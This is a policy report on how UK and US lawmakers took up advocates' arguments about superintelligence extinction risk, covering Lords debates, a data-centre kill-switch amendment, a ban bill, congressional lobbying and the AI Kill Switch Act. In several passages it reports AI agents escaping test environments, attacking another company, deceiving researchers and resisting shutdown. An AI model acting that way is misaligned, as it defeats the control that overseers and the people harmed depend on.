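Signing ControlAI's statement did not oblige lawmakers to do anything more, but from January 2026 some signatories and their colleagues began using the few procedures open to parliamentarians outside the government. They held debates in the Lords, then proposed an amendment, and in September introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Neither the amendment nor the bill has become law.

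### Two debates in the Lords

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, each time through a "question for short debate", in which peers speak for a few minutes each, a minister replies, and nobody votes. The procedure can only put an argument on the record and make a minister answer it.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate on 8 January. In the Hansard text republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), he thanked ControlAI for its support and called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity", prevent its development on British soil, and champion an international agreement prohibiting it. He also recommended the film *Ex Machina*, the kind of comparison advocates usually try to avoid, but no later speaker criticised him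 for it.

Several speakers clearly drew on ControlAI's briefing. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, explained that modern AI systems are grown rather than built. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, read out names from the 2023 extinction statement and quoted Amodei's remark about understanding 3% of how the systems work. Baroness Ritchie, from Labour, credited ControlAI's advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. These speakers could repeat the argument, as García Martínez had wanted parliamentarians to do. But because some of them relied on the same briefing, the debate is weaker evidence of independent concern.

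Only three of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister used the word "extinction". Baroness Kidron, one of ControlAI's supporters, was more troubled by British dependence on American suppliers, and told the committee that AI "will not evade human control because it suddenly becomes clever". She blamed systems that nobody is responsible for. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and talked about power cuts. Foster raised talking teddy bears and the suicides of young people who had grown attached to chatbots. Talk of extinction didn't crowd out present harms that afternoon, although the whole debate lasted less than an hour.

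Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, opened the debate on 29 January by asking about an international moratorium. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding regulation "frankly, our only hope", according to Parallel Parliament. The Bishop of Hereford also wanted a moratorium and based part of the argument on Thomas Aquinas. Foster asked the government to "formally acknowledge extinction risk from superintelligent AI as a national security priority".

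The opponents mostly accepted the danger but doubted that a moratorium was workable. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought it would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, found the idea highly desirable but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, agreed that a risk of "10% or so" was significant, but argued that superintelligence is probably a winner-takes-all contest and that Britain shouldn't hold back while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. This didn't quite answer Hunt, who had asked for an international agreement. But it shows that a lawmaker who believes everything advocates say about the power of superintelligence may conclude that his own side should build it first.

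Neither minister used the word "extinction". Lord Leong replied on 8 January that MI5's recent warning about AI evading human control was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios". He and Baroness Lloyd, who replied on 29 January, said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted Leong to ask whether that gave developers a free pass. Leong answered that it was hard to know at which level to regulate, and that he personally doubted one bill could cover everything. Lloyd declined to speculate about legislation.

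On superintelligence, the ministers pointed to research by the AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 models, and to £15 million for work on keeping AI controllable. Leong was more definite about chatbots. The technology secretary was considering further measures, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, could already fine companies up to 10% of their revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater. When Baroness Berger asked about superintelligence again on 3 February, Leong acknowledged that AI surpassing human capabilities would significantly affect national security, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Her answer moved closer to the language of ControlAI's statement but did not include a promise to act.

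### A power to switch off data centres

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's help. Amending a government bill is usually a backbencher's best chance of changing the law, because the bill is almost certain to pass. New clause 12 (NC12), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have let ministers give themselves powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. By early June it had eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent.

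Under NC12, an emergency had to meet three conditions: important computer systems were compromised, an AI system caused or contributed to this, and the result posed a "catastrophic risk". That meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. A conventional cyberattack carried out with AI could have met this threshold. A minister who used the power would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

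An MP could therefore support NC12 without believing in rogue superintelligence, which was its strength. Superintelligence appeared only near the end, where the clause required ministers to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that this could have been the first definition of superintelligence in law. That is a generous reading, because the clause describes a wider group of dangerous systems "including" those that people call superintelligent.

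The clause covered AI that was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. It arguably left out models still being tested inside a company, which should have worried anyone thinking about loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed such a case. Ahmed reports that an agent the company was testing escaped from a secure area and attacked another AI company. Even if the clause had covered the agent, British ministers couldn't have switched off an American data centre.

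MPs debated NC12 on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that it was grouped with nearly twenty other new clauses, on subjects from food supply to Chinese components. Sobel spoke, but the House never voted on his clause. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs voted on only three of the proposals, none of them about AI, and the government defeated each by at least 84 votes. The bill then passed its final Commons stage without a vote. NC12 would probably have lost too, but a vote would have shown how many MPs would defy their whips to support it.

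### From regulation to prohibition

ControlAI's statement asked for binding regulation, and the headline of Sobel's December 2025 article for the website LabourList used the same word: *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). By then, ControlAI was starting to seek a ban. It drafted a bill and invited parliamentarians on its website to get in touch if they wanted to introduce it. The actor Stephen Fry urged MPs to take up the bill, and Sobel did so on 8 September 2026.

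Fairfax and Goldsmith had both asked for prohibition in speeches in the Lords in January. Sobel was now putting forward a criminal law. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Developing such a system, intentionally or recklessly, would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Leong had given the same figures for Ofcom's powers.

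A ban on a machine that doesn't exist yet is hard to enforce, because by the time prosecutors can prove that someone has built one, it may be too late to matter. The draft therefore restricts activities it treats as precursors. Suppliers of large amounts of computing power would have to record who was using it and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology. Automated AI research would be a crime if the AI system influenced the direction of the work without human approval at each important stage.

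These provisions would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have to show that a better general-purpose model was not also materially better at hacking. The bill directly addresses the danger that critics say child-safety bills miss. It would also require much more of MPs than the statement did.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in the Commons in favour of a new law. The speech attracts attention because it comes at a busy time of day, but the bill is not guaranteed any time for debate afterwards. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that bills without government backing are often a way to raise awareness. This one did raise awareness through TIME, where Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) covered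 it together with a planned American bill.

Sobel's argument relied little on extinction. In the passages quoted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons, he told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under human control. He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and, borrowing the Brexit campaign's slogan, said "we need to take back control". This is still a frightening warning about loss of control, but the victim is the British state rather than the human species. The public case for ControlAI's request had become more conventional even as the request itself became much tougher.

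The defence think tank RUSI published *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* by Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, as he retired from the Lords. He calls the threat comparable in scale to nuclear war, but argues that a nuclear weapon, unlike superintelligent AI, can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

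Parliament listed the bill's second reading, its first proper debate, for 13 November, but that debate almost certainly didn't happen. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. "First" may be a little loose, since *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced one for the evening of 26 October. MPs had also discussed AI safety in December 2025, but in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber. Either way, Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had co-sponsored NC12, obtained the time in the main chamber that Sobel's bill had not. He planned to use the backbench debate to ask for binding rules and for limits on what he called "runaway machine intelligence", though such a debate can't make law.

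### How many signatories followed

Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. According to Stan, the signatories included fifteen former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed.

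Only MPs and peers signed the letter, so its signatories should be compared with the 93 supporters ControlAI had at Westminster in May, not with all 125. At most, around three in four of those 93 followed ControlAI from calling for regulation to calling for prohibition. The share could be lower because some people who signed the letter may never have signed the statement.

Even a somewhat lower figure would be impressive, given how much the request had changed. The campaign had won its first signatures with a vague appeal for rules and could easily have lost most of them when it proposed life sentences. But the weeks around the letter were unusual, with an Anthropic researcher resigning in public and companies disclosing that their agents had misbehaved. The signatories also only had to sign a letter to the prime minister, not vote against their party.

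### The government's answer

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of the Guardian's report, adds that the government was exploring future interventions.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a fuller explanation at Labour's conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

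This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, said Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other people's work without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Copyright law also doesn't stop a company from running a dangerous model in Britain after training it abroad, which Sobel's bill would prohibit. A shortage of data centres is a weak safeguard too, because the government is trying to build more of them. In January Lloyd had announced five "AI growth zones" to speed up their construction.

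In the same week as the letter, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill for quite different reasons. According to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026), the committee was concerned about biometric tracking without consent and algorithms biased against marginalised groups. It objected that existing law puts most of the liability on users of AI systems and too little on developers. It wanted a single independent regulator with legal powers, including the power to evaluate models before release.

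The committee's chair, Alex Sobel MP, promoted both a ban based on national security and a regulator based on human rights within about a week. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, but Sobel evidently thought he could pursue both.

This is as close as Westminster has come to a comparison in which the messenger and timing were the same. The government rejected the ban outright, but neither rejected nor promised the committee's bill. A spokesperson said that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace and praised the AI Security Institute, much as ministers had done in the Lords in January. The argument from rights received a politer answer but led to no more legislation than the call for a ban. Some of the politeness may be due to procedure, since governments are expected to reply in writing to committee reports.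 The requests were also different, and a regulator is easier for a government to accept than a ban.

The committee's proposal also weakens the complaint that arguing from concrete harms produces the wrong law. Its regulator would check models before release, and a regulator that can check for bias could also check for hacking or deception. These checks would miss a system that escaped during testing, but the proposal would still come closer to what extinction-focused advocates want than anything the government has offered.

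The refusal of both requests suggests that the word "extinction" was not the main obstacle. In these exchanges ministers talked about growth, American suppliers and "national renewal", and didn't dismiss the danger as science fiction. They had not even delivered the milder regulation that Labour promised in 2024. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister said the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth" bill. An advocate who had spoken only about fraud or bias would have met the same economic objections.

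ControlAI gained a good deal by being open. Two years after it began briefing parliamentarians who had barely heard of superintelligence, an MP had introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, with support from former ministers of several parties. There was also little visible damage to its credibility. MPs have never had to vote on the subject, so it is still unknown whether it would divide the parties.

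The government has moved a little on international cooperation. Burnham told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency and work towards a "new global code". The letter's signatories had asked him to use that presidency, so they can claim some of the credit, though the summer's alarming news also contributed. But they wanted an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, whereas Burnham spoke of capturing the benefits of AI while being clear-eyed about its risks.

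### Canada and the treaty

ControlAI has also taken its case to Canada. Lawmakers there have considered the danger in parliamentary hearings, which are a harder test for an argument than a private briefing because members can question witnesses on the record and then hear from someone who disagrees. In June 2026, more than 30 Canadian lawmakers joined a campaign for an international treaty on superintelligence. If all of them sit in the federal Parliament, they make up about 7% of its 343 MPs and 105 senators, almost the same share as ControlAI had won at Westminster.

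Unlike a call for a national ban, a call for a treaty meets Lord Markham's objection to one-sided restraint, because lawmakers can support it without restricting companies at home before their foreign rivals. But backbenchers have even less power to bring about a treaty than a ban, because in both Canada and Britain the government negotiates and signs treaties. Neither government could make a treaty effective without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

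## Extinction arguments in US congressional offices, 2023 to mid-2026

US senators heard the full extinction argument about nine months before ControlAI began its briefings at Westminster. On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators from both parties held an "AI Insight Forum" on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The senators had chosen the subject, so advocates did not have to introduce it gradually.

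### Two statements to the Senate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2023), told the senators in a written statement that developers would probably soon build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and he expected progress to continue beyond that point. He argued that once people automate a task such as chess, machines soon overtake the best humans permanently, and he expected the same to happen with scientific research, manipulation and "strategizing about how to gain power in the larger world".

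He then argued that nobody would be able to direct such systems, because developers who look inside the systems they have grown find only "trillions of fractional numbers". Humans have wiped out many species without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed, and he argued that a smarter machine could do the same to humans. If anyone built smarter-than-human AI before learning to make it want what people want, he argued, the "most likely outcome" was human extinction.

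That forecast was conditional. Bourgon said existing systems posed no existential threat, and he hoped researchers would eventually solve alignment, perhaps over several generations. To show that AI was already disrupting lives, he briefly described how image generators were threatening his wife's business in digital design assets, his only detailed example of a present harm. For the larger claim, he relied on quotations from Hinton, comparisons with chess and evolution, and MIRI's own judgement after more than a decade of research. He cited no experiment in which an AI system had done anything alarming.

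His requests ranged from small to very large, and a senator could have taken up the small ones while rejecting the largest. Congress could set up a registry of advanced AI chips or give the Commerce Department more money to stop chip smuggling. It could also require companies to test for dangerous capabilities and let the government halt development in an emergency. His largest request was for an international coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor let anyone else build it until scientists agreed that it was safe. The Future of Life Institute asked for much the same thing two years later.

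The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, took the other side. Its analyst Hodan Omaar (2023) objected mainly to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the *Financial Times*. Omaar argued that such religious metaphors are deliberately polarizing and convey a story more than facts. People had also feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and they raised this so often that the laboratory still addresses it on its website. No black hole formed, and Omaar thought it would have been misguided to stop the research.

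The comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists could answer the black-hole fear by pointing out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than particle colliders reach, but nobody had a comparable reason to be confident that people would stay in control of an AI smarter than themselves. Bourgon also used no religious language, so much of Omaar's criticism didn't apply to his statement.

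Omaar still told the senators that policymakers would have to "contend with the potential risks of AGI", because experts disagreed and policymakers couldn't know who was right. Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would devise tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response, and companies would take part voluntarily. If Bourgon was right, the institute's warning would come too late to be much use.

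Congress spent much of the next year writing reports. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, later complained about two of them, both non-binding. He noted that the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as unsupported by rigorous evidence.

### What staffers said in 2023

In Washington, advocates usually meet with an aide rather than the member of Congress. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that Orpheus, an advocate who posts under that name, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. Orpheus first consulted ten to twenty people in AI governance. Most thought the work was important and neglected, but one prominent figure told Orpheus not to go. A short mass email to technology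 staffers then led to more meetings than Orpheus had expected, mostly with junior and mid-level staff.

Staffers mostly didn't laugh at extinction as science fiction, though Orpheus had expected them to. Few had firm views about AI. Some said they could see how it might threaten global security, and some admitted to worrying about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They also asked about deepfakes and about how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

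But staffers who believed in the danger rarely planned any work on it. They had many other priorities, were glad that somebody else was thinking about extinction, and didn't expect their bosses to take it up. About one office in ten was considering AI legislation. In six to eight per cent of the meetings, Orpheus found a staffer who both cared a lot about extinction risk and could help a bill along, only about four people in all. Staffers' friendliness is also limited evidence of support, because they are polite to visitors, as British parliamentarians are.

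Many of them wanted a draft bill. Orpheus was recommending a licensing regime for advanced AI, but had explained it in a 20-plus-page response to a government consultation, and regretted not bringing something short and written like a law. Green-Lowe says the whole movement made the same mistake. He thinks that Congress panicked in the spring of 2023 over warnings from Bengio and Altman, and that advocates wasted the opportunity because they had neither a concrete policy nor a political network to push it.

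These meetings only partly tested extinction-risk framing. Orpheus introduced the subject as "global security risks", cited the Center for AI Safety's statement once it was published, and mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list. In hindsight, Orpheus would have emphasised loss of control more. Staffers didn't recoil when extinction came up, but they weren't asked to respond to an argument as stark as Bourgon's.

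In a later comment on the dialogue, Orpheus also described a drawback of the security argument. Washington's usual response to a dangerous new technology is to make sure America develops it first. An aide who hears only that AI matters for national security will probably respond the same way, as Lord Markham did in the Lords. Orpheus thinks the advocate has to explain misalignment, because a system that nobody can control is just as dangerous if America builds it.

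### The industry's reply

By the spring of 2024, advocates had well-funded opponents. POLITICO reported on a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would cause America to lose its lead to China. POLITICO had earlier reported on congressional fellows funded by donors worried about extinction.

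Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 3,410 lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022. That total includes 2,136 individuals, each counted once for every client. The Center for AI Policy had five or fewer employees for most of its first year.

Two House members show how the mood changed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and said that year that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems. In 2024, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he told POLITICO that being scared might be justified but wasn't enough for a law, and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path". He accepted that AI could do serious damage, but said that this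 didn't include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

POLITICO thought the lobbying had already led key lawmakers to tone down their warnings, and Obernolte had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists also credited the industry's efforts, citing the lack of movement on AI legislation. That lack of movement is weak evidence of the lobbying's influence, because Congress was passing very little on any subject, and Green-Lowe calls that Congress historically unproductive.

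Lieu's question was also fair. Any legislator has to answer it before writing a bill, and the sentence Lieu signed in 2023 contains no answer. Bourgon had answered it, but he was describing a future event. An advocate for children harmed by chatbots could have named the harm immediately. When Mitt Romney and three other senators wrote a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, they chose a threat posed by people, the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Green-Lowe notes that the bill made no provision for AI that escapes human control. Obernolte's remark was less fair, since Bourgon's argument involved neither malice nor robots.

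### Blank stares and more than 90 offices

Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. By May 2025 it had held 406 congressional meetings. Its openly stated reasons included biological weapons, AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and people gradually losing power to machines. It mainly asked for a law requiring independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, with a small government office that could block a release if an audit was inadequate.

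Green-Lowe found that staffers tended to respond to talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence research with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Talk of audits brought respectful interest, invitations to meet more senior staff, and requests to comment on bills. Three offices accepted his group's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed.

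His experience is often relevant to arguments about candour, but it is more useful as evidence about which policies to request. The group told staffers it was trying to prevent catastrophe whichever policy it was discussing, and it was the ban that ended meetings. He doesn't say how often he proposed one, and it may not have been often, since his group never campaigned for a ban. The group has since closed. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* says that by 2025 the group was also promoting smaller measures, including whistleblower protection and better cybersecurity.

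ControlAI began working in Washington in mid-2025 and asks for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, a request Green-Lowe thought would drive listeners away. In April 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour reported in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. One person did this work for the first four months, and a second joined for the fifth. They conclude that politicians mostly lack awareness of the danger, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win someone over.

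Both accounts come from appeals to donors, and each supports its author's strategy. They can both be true, because Green-Lowe describes how meetings ended, while ControlAI counts how many took place. A briefing that ended in blank stares would still count toward ControlAI's total. Green-Lowe, who also had no trouble getting meetings, warns that even an unwelcome group can usually get one or two with a junior aide, because humouring the group is easier than openly refusing.

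Briefings in Washington also differ somewhat from those in London, where nine in ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings were with parliamentarians themselves. ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress, a number equal to at most a fifth of the offices it briefed and about 3% of the 535 voting members. Miotti and colleagues admit they don't know whether a larger team would see members regularly or spend much of its time with aides.

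The date probably made some difference. An American advocate posting as Mass_Driver, quoted by García Martínez, met a representative in February 2025 who didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works. Two months later, a district office director asked the advocate for something to explain what a data centre is. A proposal to ban superintelligence would have puzzled both of them. ControlAI's five months of briefings began around November 2025, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, which had probably made the idea easier to recognise.

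Advocates also had better evidence by then. Bourgon had argued from analogy in 2023, but *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout prepared for congressional offices in April 2026, reported that AI systems had escaped secured environments and deceived researchers during safety tests. More evidence came that month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held back its public release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the announcement, especially among Trump administration officials. ControlAI had already reported more than 90 offices in March, however, so the announcement cannot explain its figures.

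The two requests may also have sounded different. ControlAI wants a ban that covers China as well as American companies, which answers the objection Orpheus kept hearing about losing a race. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would work better than audits if anyone could enact one, but he saw no way to help bring it about. An aide also risks little by sounding receptive to a worldwide agreement, because no single office could deliver it. Still, the accounts probably conflict mostly because one counts meetings and the other judges reactions. ControlAI has shown that a group asking for a ban can get meetings, but it hasn't published how staffers responded to the request.

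### Who spoke up afterwards

ControlAI has a good test for its briefings, which is whether the lawmaker then takes a public stance. García Martínez calls such a stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that the lawmaker understands the problem and cares about it. In Britain, ControlAI counts public declarations by lawmakers it has briefed, and it had 21 in April 2026. Miotti and colleagues list such statements among the results they hope to achieve in the United States. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives the share of briefed British lawmakers who signed up, but for Congress it gives only the number of offices briefed. ControlAI's page on its American work lists over 100 briefings and more than 195,000 messages from constituents, but names no member who took a position.

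No documented case exists, up to mid-2026, of a member of Congress publicly backing a ban because of a ControlAI briefing. Some members may have promised support in private. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices that accepted his edits because doing so would breach Washington's norms, and ControlAI may be keeping similar information private. But a prominent convert would have been hard to miss. When Bernie Sanders proposed a ban in September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so.

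The Center for AI Policy came a little closer with a milder request. It endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who had pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later sent the heads of AI companies a letter with sharp questions about their voluntary security commitments, echoing some of the language in the group's candidate questionnaire. He acted publicly after contact with advocates, though the contact was an election questionnaire and the letter was about security.

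Public testimony is better documented than private briefings. In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told Beall his testimony had made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its own systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values.

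These members took public positions on the danger soon after hearing the argument, as ControlAI hopes legislators will after its briefings. But they heard it from a former defence official at a hearing about competition with China, and the speaker and setting made the subject respectable to both parties. They didn't endorse a ban. In the same week, Congress was considering a measure to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years.

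### The roundtable of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee invited company executives, academics and policy specialists to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, members discussed both ordinary problems and the end of civilisation. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a Republican, asked about pornographic deepfakes. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised energy use and the military's use of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill.

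Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, then asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank ITIF, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work. He was still some way from Bourgon's position, but he went further than ITIF had in its 2023 statement, when it proposed only to watch for AGI and plan a response.

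Members also raised questions other than Crane's, and both parties voiced fear. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, imagined Congress failing to act and finding ten years later that "the house is on fire." Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, was more cheerful, comparing one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asking how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Still, members can easily voice alarm at a roundtable because they don't have to propose or vote for anything.

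Many of them mentioned Mythos, which suggests that Anthropic's announcement had helped persuade them. Companies were also starting to brief Congress themselves. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two firms explained their new models' hacking abilities to House Homeland Security Committee staff that month. Aides who doubted a nonprofit's warning could now hear about at least part of the danger from the companies selling the models.

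### An answer to Lieu's question

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped during testing and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The disclosure gave Lieu the specific example of harm he had asked for in 2024. Days later he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), published by Lieu's office, quotes his warning that powerful systems can "go rogue" and even resist human intervention.

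The bill would require developers of the largest AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would generally cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The argument for the bill was about loss of control, but supporters could now cite a specific incident in which a company was harmed.

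Obernolte's position had also shifted. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill relies on risk-management plans, audits and reports of potentially catastrophic incidents, all lighter measures than the licences he had rejected.

Advocates' briefings may have prepared some offices for these bills, but the timing of the kill-switch bill suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. Green-Lowe had expected Congress to act after a "warning shot" and hoped that offices would then ask his group for advice, but the group had closed by July. ControlAI supported the kill-switch bill, although a company could comply with it fully and still build a superintelligence. Most of the alarm that Solender (2026) describes in *Congress gripped by AI panic after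 doomsday warnings* was still two months away.

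## Unstated motives and the case for candour

Most advocates who met congressional staff in 2023 said whom they worked for and what they wanted. But in October POLITICO reported that a foundation that feared an AI catastrophe was exerting influence more quietly, by paying the salaries of advisers inside Senate offices, where they could help write bills.

### What POLITICO reported

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) identified the foundation as Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the most important things anyone can do.

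In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. By the time of the article, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

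Much of this was already public. Horizon had posted its fellows' biographies online, and Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" as part of the fellows' work. The foundation also publishes its grants, and lists one of $10.5 million to the think tank RAND under its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, wouldn't say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Both organisations denied screening fellows for their beliefs about AI. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", words that Horizon's page no longer included. Open Philanthropy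 also said in the document that candidates didn't need any particular worldview, so the document doesn't contradict the denial, though it made the denial look less credible.

Bordelon also obtained an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had shown a plan for AI licensing to about 40 congressional staffers. Alstott asked the recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan wasn't final.

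Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because fellows were working on laws that could affect their funder's interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. Two academics, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, made the distraction objection. Venkatasubramanian feared Congress would give AI "one shot" and use it on science fiction. Raji also thought licences would entrench the few companies able to get them, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

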